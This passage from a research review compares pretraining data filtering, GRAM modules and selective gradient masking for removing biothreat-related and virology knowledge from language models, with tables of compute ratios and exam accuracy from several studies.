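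The stories also give a measured tradeoff curve for GRAM. The designer can choose how often text from the forget topics updates the shared weights. The table gives compute ratios for three settings of this frequency and for filtering.

| | Core topics | Retained topics | Forgotten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, shared weights never updated | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| GRAM, updated 30 per cent of the time | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
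| GRAM, always updated | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Letting more of this text reach the shared weights improves performance on everything, including the topics the model is supposed to forget. Filtering did slightly better than GRAM at about the same level of forgetting, but the difference is within the margin of error.

### When half the labels are missing

In the tests so far, every text had a label, but real corpora are too large to label completely. Roland and colleagues therefore hid the labels of half the training text from models with 400 million weights. The filter treated unlabelled text as core text, which left half of each forget domain in the training data. The filtered model's forget ratio was 0.85, so it predicted the forget domains almost as well as an unfiltered model. GRAM's forget ratio was 0.60.

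A model can learn most of the facts from half the papers, because papers repeat one another. If four papers state a fact and the filter independently misses each with probability one half, at least one remains 94 per cent of the time. Like missed medical passages, the missed papers increase I(S;D) but do little to improve the model's predictions of core text. A more accurate filter could achieve nearly the same utility with less leakage, so labelling errors keep a filtered model off the frontier.

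GRAM handles unlabelled text better than the filter does because it sends that text through all the modules and updates them all. Once the labelled virology papers have trained the virology module, unlabelled ones seem to change mainly that module, which the developer later deletes. But this approach makes GRAM worse on core text, where its ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the filter with half the labels.

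A filter with perfect labels scored only 0.92 on core text. The researchers attribute this to the loss of useful transfer from the forget domains. But the unlabelled half of those domains is only 0.5 per cent of the training text, and for that to explain the score, it would have to contribute as much as about 7 per cent of the training compute. An unnoticed difference in training seems at least as likely. Under either explanation, the 0.92 at 400 million weights makes the 0.99 at 800 million seem less reliable.

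Igor Shilov and colleagues had studied missing labels earlier, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025). Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of an ordinary network for the forget domain. Labelled text from that domain updates only the reserved part, which the developer sets to zero after training. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, the final model learned only as much Spanish from that text as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

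This protection improved as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. Shilov and colleagues also found direct evidence for the mechanism, since unlabeled Spanish text updated the reserved weights proportionally more than the others. But Spanish and English are easy for the network to tell apart because they share few words. A network might not separate virology from immunology as well, since the two fields have much of their vocabulary in common.

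### Wikipedia without biology

Shilov and colleagues then applied the method to biology. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where 3.7 per cent of tokens are on biology, a setup much like the one Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, where biological facts often appear. The table shows compute penalties (one minus the compute ratio) in per cent.

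| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

As with medicine, replacing the removed documents with other text improved the filtered models on general subjects. For the weak filter, the gain was larger than expected from the extra 4 per cent of text. Perhaps a small model also benefits from having fewer subjects to learn.

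The 7 per cent penalty also understates how much the neighbouring sciences depend on biology, because the weak filter gave the model more text about those sciences too. If they would otherwise have gained 10 per cent, as general subjects did, the missing biology articles lowered their compute ratio by about 15 per cent.

Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge from the model. It harmed performance on the neighbouring sciences more than one filter did and less than the other, and at any given loss on those sciences it had the highest loss on biology. But it slowed learning on general subjects, by 5 per cent in this analysis and 6 per cent elsewhere in the paper. The results were similar when the researchers used masking to remove military subjects instead of biology.

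The biology ratios here, 0.01 to 0.05, are far below the 0.69 for GRAM's forget domains, partly because the two studies use different baselines. Roland and colleagues compare a model with earlier stages of one large training run, while Shilov and colleagues compare it with smaller models that finished their training. These smaller models generally reach a given loss with less compute, so the same loss corresponds to a lower ratio. The smallest of them used about 1/56 of the full compute, so the 99 per cent penalty also depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the measurements.

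Log loss can exaggerate forgetting, as it did in the medicine experiment, so Shilov and colleagues adjusted each token's overall probability after training, using text from both the forget and retain domains. Biology losses stayed high, so low overall probabilities for unfamiliar words don't fully explain them.

### Exam scores at larger scale

Loss on text only indirectly measures what a model can do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on exam questions. These models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tried to remove biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning facts related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves.

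The first filter flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. One version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. In other versions, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents and returned many to the corpus. Even the most elaborate filter added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

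The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 25 on the proxy questions. The last column is the average score across a broad exam (MMLU) and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter in main stage / final stage | Proxy questions, options shown | Proxy questions, options not shown | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Terms / terms | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
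| Terms / terms and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Terms and classifier / same | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Terms and classifier / terms | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their higher scores with options may partly reflect test-taking tricks. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original exam. O'Brien and colleagues discarded about a third of the questions because other models could answer them from the options alone, but weaker clues may remain in the rest.

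The general averages show no consistent loss, but they can't rule out a small one. The best filtered model's 1.8-point advantage comes almost entirely from one test, in which models guess the last word of a passage. It scored 7 points above the unfiltered model there, and there is no obvious reason why removing virology should help with that. If scores on one test vary this much from model to model, a loss equivalent to 1 per cent of the training compute would be too small to detect.

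The term filter also removed a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set, it caught 98 per cent of the proxy documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was proxy documents. That share was probably lower in the training corpus. With a stricter definition of what to remove, the classifier would have removed only 0.9 per cent of the documents in the main stage, about a ninth of what the term filter removed. General scores were similar, which suggests that the remaining text was enough to learn most of the same skills from.

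The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. They did well on a separate set of 1,000 questions about biological threats when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Like the models without medicine, they also resisted retraining better than unlearned models.

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they judged the result. Later that month, Anthropic published some figures. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of what they call a medium-sized model. They replaced the removed documents, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same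 number of documents.

The filter reduced accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing scores 25. Performance on general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, and harmless chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. But the filter removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing on the harmful questions, so this result is weak evidence about how much other abilities would suffer if nearly all of that advantage were removed. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, the main losses were in chemistry and biology.

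Their work also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. On artificial test documents, the most accurate classifier was a large language model given written instructions. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

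### A small tax or easily separated domains?

These results could mean that keeping a small dual-use domain out of a model's training data does very little harm to its other abilities. The studies used different corpora, filters and measures, and all found that filtering caused little or no loss of performance on distant subjects. The story topics came from an alphabetical list, so the researchers did not pick them for convenience. A narrow technical domain is also the right test if a developer only needs to exclude specialised facts about biological threats, because few other texts depend on such facts.

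The loss in general performance may also look small because the researchers tested domains that were easy to separate from the rest. Roland and colleagues label whole datasets, so an educational web page about influenza counts as core text. In the medicine experiment, which used the same collection of web pages and classed virology as medicine, 77 per cent of the documents contained medical tokens. Training "without virology" in the GRAM study therefore still included a good deal of text about viruses and left out mainly the research papers. This keeps the loss small but also removes less of the model's knowledge of virology.

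An average over core text can also hide a large increase in loss on a small subject. With b = 0.05, a ratio of 0.99 means the average loss is 0.05 per cent higher. If the whole increase fell on 1 per cent of the core text, the loss there would be 5 per cent higher, and the compute ratio for that text would be only 0.38. The loss on a subject the size of virology's nearest neighbours could rise this much without lowering the overall ratio below 0.99.

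The evidence on neighbouring subjects supports the second reading, though it comes mostly from small models. Removing biology from Wikipedia made the model worse at medicine and chemistry, even with extra text on those subjects. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate capabilities that overlap substantially, and they have not checked their trends in production models. A more demanding test would remove virology from the web pages as well as the research papers, then measure compute ratios separately for immunology, epidemiology and vaccine research at several model sizes.
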